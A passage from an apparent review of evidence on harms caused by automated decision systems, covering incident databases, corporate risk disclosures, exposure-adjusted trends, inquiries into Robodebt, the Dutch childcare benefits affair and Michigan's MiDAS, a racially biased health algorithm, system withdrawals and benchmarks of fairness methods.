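|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content; system failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
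| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap in malicious use is wide for developers, at 4% against 22% for incidents. The evidence about researchers is weaker, partly because people classified the researchers' risks by hand, whereas a language model, GPT-4o, classified the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the researchers' list, it wrongly put 32 of the 967 risks under malicious use. Similar errors on the incidents could explain up to about three points of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents.

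The developers' percentages also depend heavily on copying. The comparison counts every warning on every card, including duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. A warning about bias on one popular model may therefore count hundreds of times because other developers reused its card. Only 9,668 of the 461,181 cards, about 2%, had a risk section with any substance, and tens of thousands still had the template's unfilled prompt.

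For automated decisions, the most relevant domain is discrimination and toxic content, which accounts for 44% of developers' warnings and 27% of incidents. This domain includes both biased hiring models and chatbots that insult people, so the 27% does not measure unfair decisions alone. Overreliance, which includes a caseworker accepting a wrong score without checking it, accounts for 2% of incidents, but this share may be low only because reporters rarely see inside benefit offices. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about socioeconomic harms, which take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They regard researchers' interest in these harms as foresight.

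### How organisations respond

News reports also contain evidence about what happens after an incident. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the actions described in 9,705 articles from the three databases. It found at least one action in 6,893 articles. The remaining 29% may describe incidents that nobody responded to, or may leave out the response.

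The team compared these actions with the taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues built from 831 mitigations in policy documents, and added nine subcategories for actions that did not fit. The model then gave each article up to five labels. Of the 23,994 labels, 14,365 belong to the original subcategories and 9,629 to the new ones.

The paper describes the result as a 67% expansion, which is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones:

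9,629 / 14,365 ≈ 0.67

As a share of all labels, the new ones come to

9,629 / 23,994 ≈ 0.40

The original taxonomy therefore covered about 60% of the labels, so the headline figure does not mean that it missed two-thirds. Even 40% may overstate what was missing, because the model could assign a new label to an action that an old one would also have fitted. For example, the original subcategory for incident response could have included some decisions to shut a system down.

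Two of the new subcategories, incident investigation and training and support, belong to existing categories. The other seven form four new categories:

| New category | What it includes | What it could mean in the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Removing a feature; limiting where people use a system | The office switches off automatic suspension of payments |
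| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, court orders, investigations, fines | A court orders the office to hear claimants before it stops payment |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, sanctions, taxes, bans on buying a product | The office compensates claimants, or the government stops buying from the supplier |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility; denying that any harm occurred | The office insists that the system complies with the law |

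The first three include much that guidance for developers tends to leave out, especially action by courts and regulators. Avoidance and denial is not mitigation, because denying a harm makes it neither less likely nor less severe. If the office did stop 4,900 honest payments, denying it would probably delay repayment and make the harm worse. There would be no harm to mitigate if the allegation were false. Popchanovska and colleagues describe such denials as a way to limit liability rather than reduce harm.

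Denials are still worth recording, since a researcher might want to know how often organisations deny harm that a court later confirms. But including them means that only some of the responses the study counts are mitigations. The study also counts lawsuits, which help claimants only if they lead to a payment or a change in the system.

The labels also rely on what organisations told reporters. The "mitigations" extracted from one article about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children include an apology and the company's assurance that it acts quickly when it finds such material. The paper does not test which responses worked, despite its title.

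Its checks on the labels were fairly light. The team reviewed 300 labelled texts and discussed their accuracy until they agreed, but did not report a kappa. Changing the model's instructions altered each category's share by only 1 to 3 percentage points, which shows that the labels were stable but not that they were correct.

The taxonomy can't be used to count redress either. It puts compensation in the same subcategory as taxes, sanctions and trade restrictions, so even an accurate total for that subcategory would not show how many people received compensation.

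### What companies tell investors

A company's own reports could reveal harms that journalists miss. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their *material* risks to investors, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether these disclosures cover the kinds of harm that AI systems have caused.

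They classified both incidents and passages from filings by the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains, which they call risk types. For each incident, they checked whether the company had named that type of risk in the filings in force when it happened, and whether it did so in the next filing. Only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents involved a registered company with suitable filings before and after:

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
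|---|---|---|
| Disclosed at the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed at the next filing | 7 | 950 |

In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk afterwards for 67% of system failures, such as crashes, false information and security breaches, but for only 2% of social system harms. Counting general warnings as disclosure raises these rates. In a sample of 94 incidents matched to disclosures, one of the coders judged that 43 of the matches relied on general passages such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed".

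Companies might disclose more system failures beforehand simply because they mention that kind of risk more often. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. With the types shuffled, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms beforehand. They actually disclosed 62% and 1%. Chance therefore explains much of the disclosure of system failures, but not why companies disclosed so few social system harms.

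"Social system harm" is also narrower here than in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. It covers disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power, and includes only 169 incidents. The 2% figure does not show whether companies warn investors that their systems could damage trust in public services.

#### Why harm to other people drops out

The legal test explains much of this pattern. If a listed company with annual revenue of $10 billion had sold the benefit office its fraud model, and each of the 4,900 honest claimants had lost $1,000, their combined loss would be $4.9 million. Repaying all of it would cost the company about 0.05% of its annual revenue, which an investor could reasonably ignore. In practice, claimants would probably seek compensation from the office, and the company might pay nothing.

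This standard is called *financial materiality*. Its defenders argue that serious harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. That argument works best when identifiable people can bring a claim. Disinformation harms the public as a whole, so there may be nobody who can sue. Under the alternative, *double materiality*, companies would also report harm to other people, whether or not it costs the company anything.

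Discrimination and harm to employment fall between the two extremes, with companies never disclosing 55% to 64% of incidents of each type. Companies rarely respond to these incidents by disclosing the risk. Of 82 discrimination incidents whose risk type the company had not already disclosed, only one led to disclosure in the next filing. Of 68 such employment incidents, 14 did.

Coverage of a group of five risk types that includes both has improved, and the share never disclosed fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. But companies began mentioning many AI risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, and seldom in response to their own incidents. The improvement may reflect companies adding a standard paragraph about AI more than paying closer attention to applicants.

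Companies had previously disclosed the risk in 58% of incidents involving systems they only supplied, compared with 24% of those involving systems they only used, such as a credit-scoring model bought by a bank. The study mostly excludes public agencies because they don't file with the SEC, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no registered company.

Allmendinger and colleagues recommend either double materiality, under which companies report their effects on society as well as their own financial risks, or regulators who can make harm expensive. They cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish safety records in their financial filings. Their AI examples give more support to enforcement. Meta, for instance, shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

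### Rising harm and falling harm per use

None of these databases records how many decisions automated systems make, which makes trends hard to interpret. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the AIID's total at just over 750 incidents, and that total had almost doubled by 2026. AI may have become more harmful, or people may have used it more or reported more of what went wrong.

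Mengesha and colleagues propose to separate these explanations by estimating harm and *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm to occur. Suppose the benefit office extends its system to two neighbouring regions and also improves the model:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims screened | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Honest claims | 98,000 | 294,000 |
| Honest claims wrongly stopped | 4,900 | 8,820 |
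| Share of honest claims wrongly stopped | 5% | 3% |

Total harm rises by 80%, although each honest claimant's risk falls by 40%. A newspaper could report that thousands more people had lost their payments, the office could reply that its system had become safer, and both would be correct. An incident database might contain only one entry for each year, which would show neither change.

The proposal sorts such trends into four groups:

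| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The benefit office would count as "mitigating". The label is a little misleading because it describes a trend without showing that any particular mitigation caused it. It also does not indicate the scale of the harm, which Mengesha and colleagues warn can be large and growing in this group. A fuller assessment would subtract the wrongful refusals that caseworkers would have made without the system.

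The method works best where companies have to report harm. US regulators require certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated vehicles. They recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance travelled more than tripled, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

Their estimate for chatbots is less reliable. They calculate that US users had roughly 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, with bad responses in 2.4 million, and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 4 million. The share with bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%. But to get the number of bad responses, they multiplied the number of conversations by a failure rate based on OpenAI's own tests. The apparent improvement depends on OpenAI's figures, which they also applied to its competitors.

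Data on automated decisions can be too poor for even this kind of estimate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether wrongful arrests due to facial recognition were becoming more common in the United States. Campaigners had documented ten cases by the end of 2024, but others may never have reached a court or newspaper. State and local police carry out most of the searches, and nobody keeps a full count. The team classified the trend as unknown.

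The benefit office is better placed, because its records show how many claims the system screens and flags. To estimate how many honest claimants the system cuts off, staff would have to investigate a random sample of stopped payments, because counting successful appeals would leave out everyone who never appealed.

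## Inquiries and case studies of deployed systems

Official inquiries can demand documents and question officials, so they can show what happened inside an office between a wrong calculation and a stopped payment, which news reports rarely do. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Investigators can use such evidence to work out the order of events, who knew about a fault and why nobody corrected it.

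Inquiries can't show how common such failures are. Governments usually order them after victims, lawyers and journalists have turned a failure into a scandal, so the sample leaves out systems that work well and systems that fail unnoticed. It also leaves out offices that took the same shortcuts without a disaster, which are needed to estimate how much each shortcut raises the risk. Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, Michigan's MiDAS system and an American health-risk algorithm are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how harm happens.

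### Robodebt: a year's wages spread evenly

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services proposed it, the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015, and it covered payments going back to 2010–11. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the department relied on annual pay data from the tax office. Its program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's wages in every fortnight, a method called *income averaging*.

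In a simplified example, a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job and claims benefit from January to June. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged wages | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
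| Benefit due on actual wages | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | No claim | A$50 |

The last figure comes from the benefit rule:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. But she owes nothing. Both the tax record and her own reports to the benefit office were correct. The debt appears only because the calculation moves half her wages into months when she had none.

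Income averaging works for people whose pay hardly changes during the year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an academic who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, explains that many benefit recipients don't have such steady earnings. Averaging is especially likely to misstate students' earnings, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

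The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies, but now a recipient who disputed the average had to find payslips that could be several years old. If she didn't, her debt was calculated from the average, and a debt collector might call. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the Royal Commission's statement that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

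The number of people affected depends on what is counted. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, apparently using a broader definition. An error rate would not mean much here because, although some people may have been overpaid, an average was not lawful proof of it.

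#### Why the warnings did not stop it

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the Robodebt scheme continued until 2019, although several oversight bodies had looked into it and members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals had rejected income averaging in many cases. The New Daily adds that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019.

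The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) helps to explain how a department could keep losing appeals without changing its method. It recommended that the benefits agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings of that kind. Without such arrangements, a ruling against income averaging could cancel one woman's debt while the program kept calculating other people's debts the same way, so contestability helped individuals but did not act as a check on the system.

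Only a few of the 57 recommendations deal mainly with automation or data matching. One calls for plain-language notice, a clear path to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Another proposes a body to audit automated decisions. Most of the others concern how officials obtain legal advice, treat debtors and listen to frontline staff. The computing reviews of measures and mitigations barely cover these subjects.

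Redress took more than a decade. Victims and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, but the Royal Commission later uncovered information that the court had not considered when it approved the deal. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, more than the unlawful debts it raised. Ministers then proposed to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports. Without the exemption, the compensation could have counted as income and reduced a recipient's benefit.

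### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt calculated debts in a way that Australian law did not permit. Dutch officials caused much of the harm in the childcare benefits affair by enforcing a rule that the courts accepted for years.

The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaimed it if they turned out not to qualify. A committee of MPs examined how it did so in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and singled out three practices. Under "all or nothing", an error could cost a parent the entire allowance. Say she received €9,000 towards childcare costs of €12,000 and could not document €300 of those costs. A proportionate rule would reclaim the same share of the allowance:

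9,000 × 300 / 12,000 = €225

Under all or nothing she owed €9,000, forty times as much.

Under the "80/20" approach, officials acted against whole groups of parents on the assumption that most were guilty, and accepted that they would also pursue law-abiding ones. Parents who officials decided had acted with malice or gross negligence could not get a payment plan. Together, these practices meant that a parent could come under suspicion because of the group she was in, owe everything because of a small error, and have to pay it all at once.

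The law had no hardship clause, so officials had little room to make exceptions. Appeals did not help much either, because the administrative courts upheld the harsh approach until October 2019, in some respects going beyond what the law required. Civil servants at the social affairs ministry had warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a severe penalty for parents who didn't know the rules. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but ministers treated it as an isolated case.

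The committee described the allowance as a mass process that took little account of individual circumstances. The tax office also used nationality when it selected cases by risk, but the committee's remit excluded risk profiles and blacklists, which the Dutch data protection authority investigated instead. The most cited inquiry into the affair is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm, but much better evidence about the rules that turned a selected case into a ruinous debt. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people* (2024) reports a second parliamentary inquiry's finding that digitisation and budget cuts reduced access to help for people who struggled with forms, while stricter fraud laws made the consequences of a mistake more severe.

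Parents also lost homes and marriages, and the authorities removed many of their children. Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) gives two official counts of children taken into care, 2,090 from the statistics agency and 3,058 from the justice department. Neither figure shows how many removals the debts caused, because some families had other problems too.

#### Who counts as a victim

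In January 2021, Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) put the number of wrongly accused families at around 10,000. By June 2026, 44,000 people had received compensation. But the newspaper NRC, citing internal documents and seven people close to the process, reported that at least 20,000 of them were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not give a figure without reassessing every file.

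The dispute concerns "stop letters", which told parents that their allowance was about to end and gave them a chance to respond. The government treated parents who had received no letter as victims of official bias. It assumed its record of letters was incomplete and took parents at their word, since it did not want to put the burden of proof on them again. Government auditors have since found the record accurate. Officials could have consulted it from the start without asking parents for anything, but NRC's sources say the ministers in charge blocked its use.

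The ministry won't reclaim the money. But the mistaken payments also delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) reports that about 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their actual losses when the country's highest administrative court ruled on the delays in December 2026. The court suspended the usual fines for late decisions on these applications until June 2027 because it saw no prospect of fines speeding them up. One of the bodies handling claims was completing about 300 a month in September and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris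 grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

Even a large payment may not restore a family's position. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) describes a mother from whom the state reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight years. She lost her home twice. When she later got almost €200,000 back, all of it went to her creditors. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had also acted unlawfully towards her three children, because it could have foreseen what the debts would do to them. The court has not yet decided the damages. It called the case exceptional even for this affair and stressed that the ruling does not automatically cover other children.

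### MiDAS: averaging again, with an accusation of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The state introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis left the unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could find someone guilty of fraud without any staff involved. Some of its cases went back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

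The agency later reviewed its findings from that period, which covered roughly 50,000 cases and 40,000 people. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) report the results for two groups:

| | Computer alone | Computer with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
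| Fraud findings | More than 20,000 | About 28,000 |
| Reviewed by May 2017 | More than 20,000 | 14,454 |
| Share of reviewed findings that failed | 93% | 47.5% |

The 93% is a share of MiDAS's fraud accusations, not of all the claims it processed. The state auditor had earlier found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That is weaker evidence. People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so an error rate from appeals alone would normally be too high, but the later review found almost the same rate.

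The error rate was half as high in cases that involved staff, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have seen stronger ones. Measuring their contribution would take a controlled test. The reasons for the reversals are more informative. In 72% of the cases that the agency overturned despite staff involvement, it had spread a person's wages over a whole quarter. A man who earned $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job would average $200 a week, so he would appear to have hidden $200 of wages in each of the nine weeks when he truthfully reported none.

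The system made the same averaging mistake as Robodebt, but over a shorter period, and it drew a harsher conclusion by treating a mismatch as evidence of fraud. Staff who applied the same rule reached the same wrong result. Averaging accounts for about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals. Without those, the agency would have overturned about 1,920 of the 14,454 cases, or 13%.

But a reversal did not always mean that the person was innocent. The US Department of Labor had ruled out the averaging method, so the agency dropped such a case unless the employer reported weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had still accused them without adequate evidence.

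Much of the remaining error arose because the agency had not asked claimants for information before ruling. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant during the review and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it already had the new information, which had arrived after the ruling. According to Open Minds, the state auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

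By May 2017 the agency had refunded $722,093, or roughly $800 per case. It owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases with staff involvement, and in many of the others it had never collected the penalty. An accusation of fraud can also do damage that a refund doesn't cover. The University of Michigan notes that people waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud rulings in August 2015 but kept the software. More than eight years later, it was still planning to replace its "antiquated" system, according to the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

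### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help, and these algorithms affect millions of patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one that predicted costs instead of illness. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients.

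Two equally ill patients might have different healthcare costs next year: $10,000 for one and $6,000 for the other, who struggles to see a doctor. A programme that admits everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 would admit the first patient and exclude the second, even if its model predicted both costs exactly. More accurate predictions would make this worse in one respect, because fewer patients like the second would be admitted through random error.

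At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, Black patients would receive 465 instead of 177, so the bias had denied them about 62% of the places they should have had.

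Whether a fairness measure detects this fault depends on which outcome is compared with the scores. An analyst who compared predicted with actual costs could find the scores equally accurate for both groups and conclude that the algorithm was fair. The researchers found the gap by comparing scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. This required both scores and health records, which outsiders seldom get.

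Patients could hardly have found the fault themselves. Unlike a welfare recipient who gets a demand for A$5,850, a patient who is not invited to join a programme gets no letter and may not know that anything has happened. She also can't easily prove her loss, because the estimate is for a population and doesn't show which patients would have had a place. No compensation scheme comparable to those for the three benefit systems appears to have followed.

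### Which faults a better model would have prevented

The table sets out how far comparisons between groups and more accurate models could have helped in the four cases.

| Harm mechanism | Clearest cases | Would a comparison between groups reveal it? | Would a more accurate model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system applies an unlawful or excessive rule | Robodebt, MiDAS, Dutch affair | For averaging, if the groups are people with steady and irregular pay; for full repayment, no | For averaging, only with wages for each pay period; for full repayment, no |
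| The model predicts the wrong thing | Health-risk algorithm | Yes, if the comparison uses illness instead of cost | No |
| The person must disprove the finding | Robodebt, Dutch affair | No | No, but fewer innocent people would face the task |
| Staff no longer check cases | Robodebt, MiDAS | No | Partly, since there would be fewer errors to catch |
| Officials ignore warnings | Robodebt, Dutch affair | No | No |
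| Collection starts before a proper review | Robodebt | No | No, but fewer innocent people would have to pay |

Fairness measures would have been most useful for the health-risk algorithm, and they could have exposed the use of nationality in Dutch risk selection. But even if the Dutch tax office had selected parents of every nationality at the same rate, a parent who could not document €300 would still have owed €9,000.

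For Robodebt and MiDAS, accuracy was the bigger problem, but a more sophisticated model could not have solved it, because no algorithm can determine which weeks someone worked from a single annual earnings total. The agencies needed to check payslips or phone employers, which automation was supposed to make unnecessary.

A small audit would have quickly shown how often MiDAS was wrong. If staff had investigated 20 of its automatic fraud findings, chosen at random, they could have expected 18 or 19 to fail. But an auditor has to check findings against the right standard. An audit that checked only whether the program had averaged wages as specified would have found no errors in Robodebt, and Dutch officials who demanded the whole allowance back were following the rule. In those cases somebody also had to ask whether the rule was lawful and proportionate.

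The later mechanisms in the table explain why errors did so much damage for so long. Any large benefit office will make mistakes, with or without a computer. If a recipient can respond before payment stops, and the office studies the appeals it loses, a wrong calculation causes her a few weeks of worry. With neither safeguard, officials can repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. We can't tell from the cases which safeguard would have prevented the most harm, because the mechanisms occurred together.

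### Taking a harmful system out of use

An office that can't repair a system can stop using it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined 40 systems that critics wanted withdrawn, from chatbots and face recognition to Medicaid algorithms. They collected cases from incident databases, research papers, web searches and conversations with experts, then built a timeline of each from public documents. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40.

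That 60% is not a success rate for campaigns, because the researchers chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public material to reconstruct events, which favours prominent disputes. They also counted a product as abandoned if even one user had dropped it. PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, counts as abandoned although only some of the dozens of US police departments that had used it had stopped.

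The timelines are more useful. They contain up to six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that the system exists or that it does harm |
| Diagnosis | Critics audit its output or request records of how officials designed it |
| Dissemination | Campaigners and journalists publicise the evidence |
| Dialogue | The owner answers, denies the harm or faces critics in court |
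| Decision | The owner repairs, keeps or drops the system, or a court or legislature bans it |
| Death | The organisation moves to another process, and people seek justice for past decisions |

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use on other people. Chatbot users can see a bad answer and post it online, but people affected by an automated decision may not know that an algorithm was involved. Systems that other procedures depended on were also harder to withdraw. After courts struck down algorithms for allocating home care, officials had to improvise a replacement, such as training human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that system owners plan and budget for a replacement in advance.

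Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, sometimes soon after bad publicity. Oregon's human services department spent four years working on a child-welfare screening tool, then dropped it within weeks of a news investigation. Court cases took much longer. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, plus over $40,000 on experts, to secure a settlement over cuts to their clients' care budgets. Intervening before launch may take the least time and money. Missouri published its plan for a home-care algorithm in advance, and outside researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. They found it would severely cut care for many people.

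Withdrawing a system prevents further decisions but does not redress past ones. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations that dropped a system already in use did not, in most cases, reopen its earlier decisions. As far as they could tell, nobody went back to the résumés that an abandoned recruiting tool had rejected. But British exam boards used teachers' assessments to replace all the grades that an algorithm had assigned in 2020, and the Idaho settlement restored people's original care budgets.

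Compensation was even rarer. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care its algorithm had cut, and nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. The study's other main example is the €30,000 that the Dutch government paid to families, but those payments went to parents in the childcare affair. The Dutch system on the study's list of 40 is SyRI, the fraud-detection program that a court stopped in 2020. The study therefore has even fewer examples of compensation for its listed systems than it appears to.

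The study also does not show whether people fared better after withdrawal. A home-care assessor may make better decisions than the algorithm she replaces, or just different mistakes. Researchers would have to compare decisions made before and after withdrawal, including how many wrong ones the office corrected.

Meanwhile, a supplier can sell the same product elsewhere. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica, and another firm later bought some of its technology. When Arkansas lost in court, the state paid the settlement and the organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues want suppliers to share that liability, which would give them a reason to fix a fault for every customer once one customer had found it.

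## Experiments on mitigations: model changes and human review

An experiment, unlike an inquiry, can test a single remedy by applying it to some cases and withholding it from comparable ones. The remedies researchers test most often are changing the model so that it treats groups more equally and having a person review the model's advice.

### Setting a threshold for each group

Suppose the benefit office's model gives each claim a risk score from 0 to 100, and the office stops payment at 60 or above. At that threshold the model flags 13% of honest migrants and 3% of other honest claimants. The office can equalise these false-positive rates by moving the threshold for one group or both. In the table, migrants make a fifth of the honest claims and a fifth of the fraudulent ones. The results in the last column are invented but plausible.

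| Thresholds | Honest migrants flagged | Other honest claimants flagged | All honest claimants flagged | Fraudulent claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 2,548 (13%) | 2,352 (3%) | 4,900 | 1,600 |
| 75 for migrants, 50 for others | 980 (5%) | 3,920 (5%) | 4,900 | 1,640 |
| 80 for migrants, 60 for others | 588 (3%) | 2,352 (3%) | 2,940 | 1,488 |

The middle option spares 1,568 honest migrants but cuts off 1,568 other honest claimants instead. The last option stops 1,960 fewer payments to honest claimants than the middle one, but both reduce the gap between groups to zero, so they score the same on a measure of that gap. A manager whom the ministry judges on fraud caught would choose the middle option.

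Equalising one error rate can also leave another unequal. If the 1,640 fraudulent claims in the middle row include 280 of the 400 made by migrants and 1,360 of the 1,600 made by others, the system catches 70% of fraud by migrants and 85% of fraud by others. Under the new thresholds, a flag still stops payment before anyone contacts the claimant, and a misread form still produces the same wrong score.

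The method needs information that many organisations don't have. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that many methods for adjusting a model's output require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. They compared almost 400 variations of more than 20 methods on ten datasets. Their goal was predictive parity, meaning that a given score implies the same likelihood of the outcome in every group, and they found it hard to achieve without group data. The benefit office would also have to know which flagged claimants were honest, so it would need to investigate a random sample before setting the thresholds.

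### Benchmarks of fairness methods

In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) asked whether combining several fairness methods works better than using one. They tested nine methods that act before, during or after training, both individually and in 50 combinations, on four public datasets.

Using more methods brought the groups closer together on average. The two groups were within one percentage point of each other on 2% of the group measures with no method, and on 12% with three. But adding a third method improved fairness only half the time and made predictions worse 75% of the time.

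Performance also fell more for the people the methods were supposed to help. The researchers measured it partly by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. With three methods, the F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the privileged group and from 63% to 49% for the unprivileged group, widening the gap from 6 points to 12.

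A narrower gap can even mean that everyone is worse off. On one dataset used to predict who has a high income, 13 methods or combinations of methods narrowed the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates. A false negative here is a high earner whom the model labels a low earner, much like a deserving applicant whom a bank refuses. In 10 of the 13 cases, the false-negative rate rose for at least one group, and in only three did it fall for both. Ghai and colleagues therefore want fairness measures that also record how each group's error rate changes.

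In a larger benchmark, *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) studied at which stage developers should intervene when a model learns from privacy-protected data. They trained models on synthetic records, which imitate real ones and include the calibrated noise of differential privacy. They tested eight fairness methods on four datasets, with three kinds of model and 12 levels of privacy, and repeated each run 20 times.

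The table compares models that used a fairness method with models trained on the same synthetic records without one.

| Gap between groups | Average change | Share of comparisons in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions for people who merit them | 12 points narrower | 73% |
| Favourable predictions overall | 9 points narrower | 74% |
| Accuracy | 2 points wider | 40% |

Methods that adjust the output after training did best on the researchers' combined score, which gave equal weight to predictive performance and the gap between groups. The best output adjustment beat the best change to the training data in 73% of comparisons and beat the best change to training itself in 79%. Its average advantage was 0.02 to 0.03 on that score, equivalent to three or four percentage points of accuracy for a model with no gap between groups.

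That advantage is useful, but it depends on choosing the best method of each kind after seeing the results. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that output adjustments do well because they don't have to learn from noisy data, so the advantage may be smaller for an office that trains on real records. The tests of statistical significance also treat thousands of runs as separate evidence, although all the runs come from four datasets, so the tests are a poor guide to how the methods would rank on another dataset.

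### From public datasets to live systems

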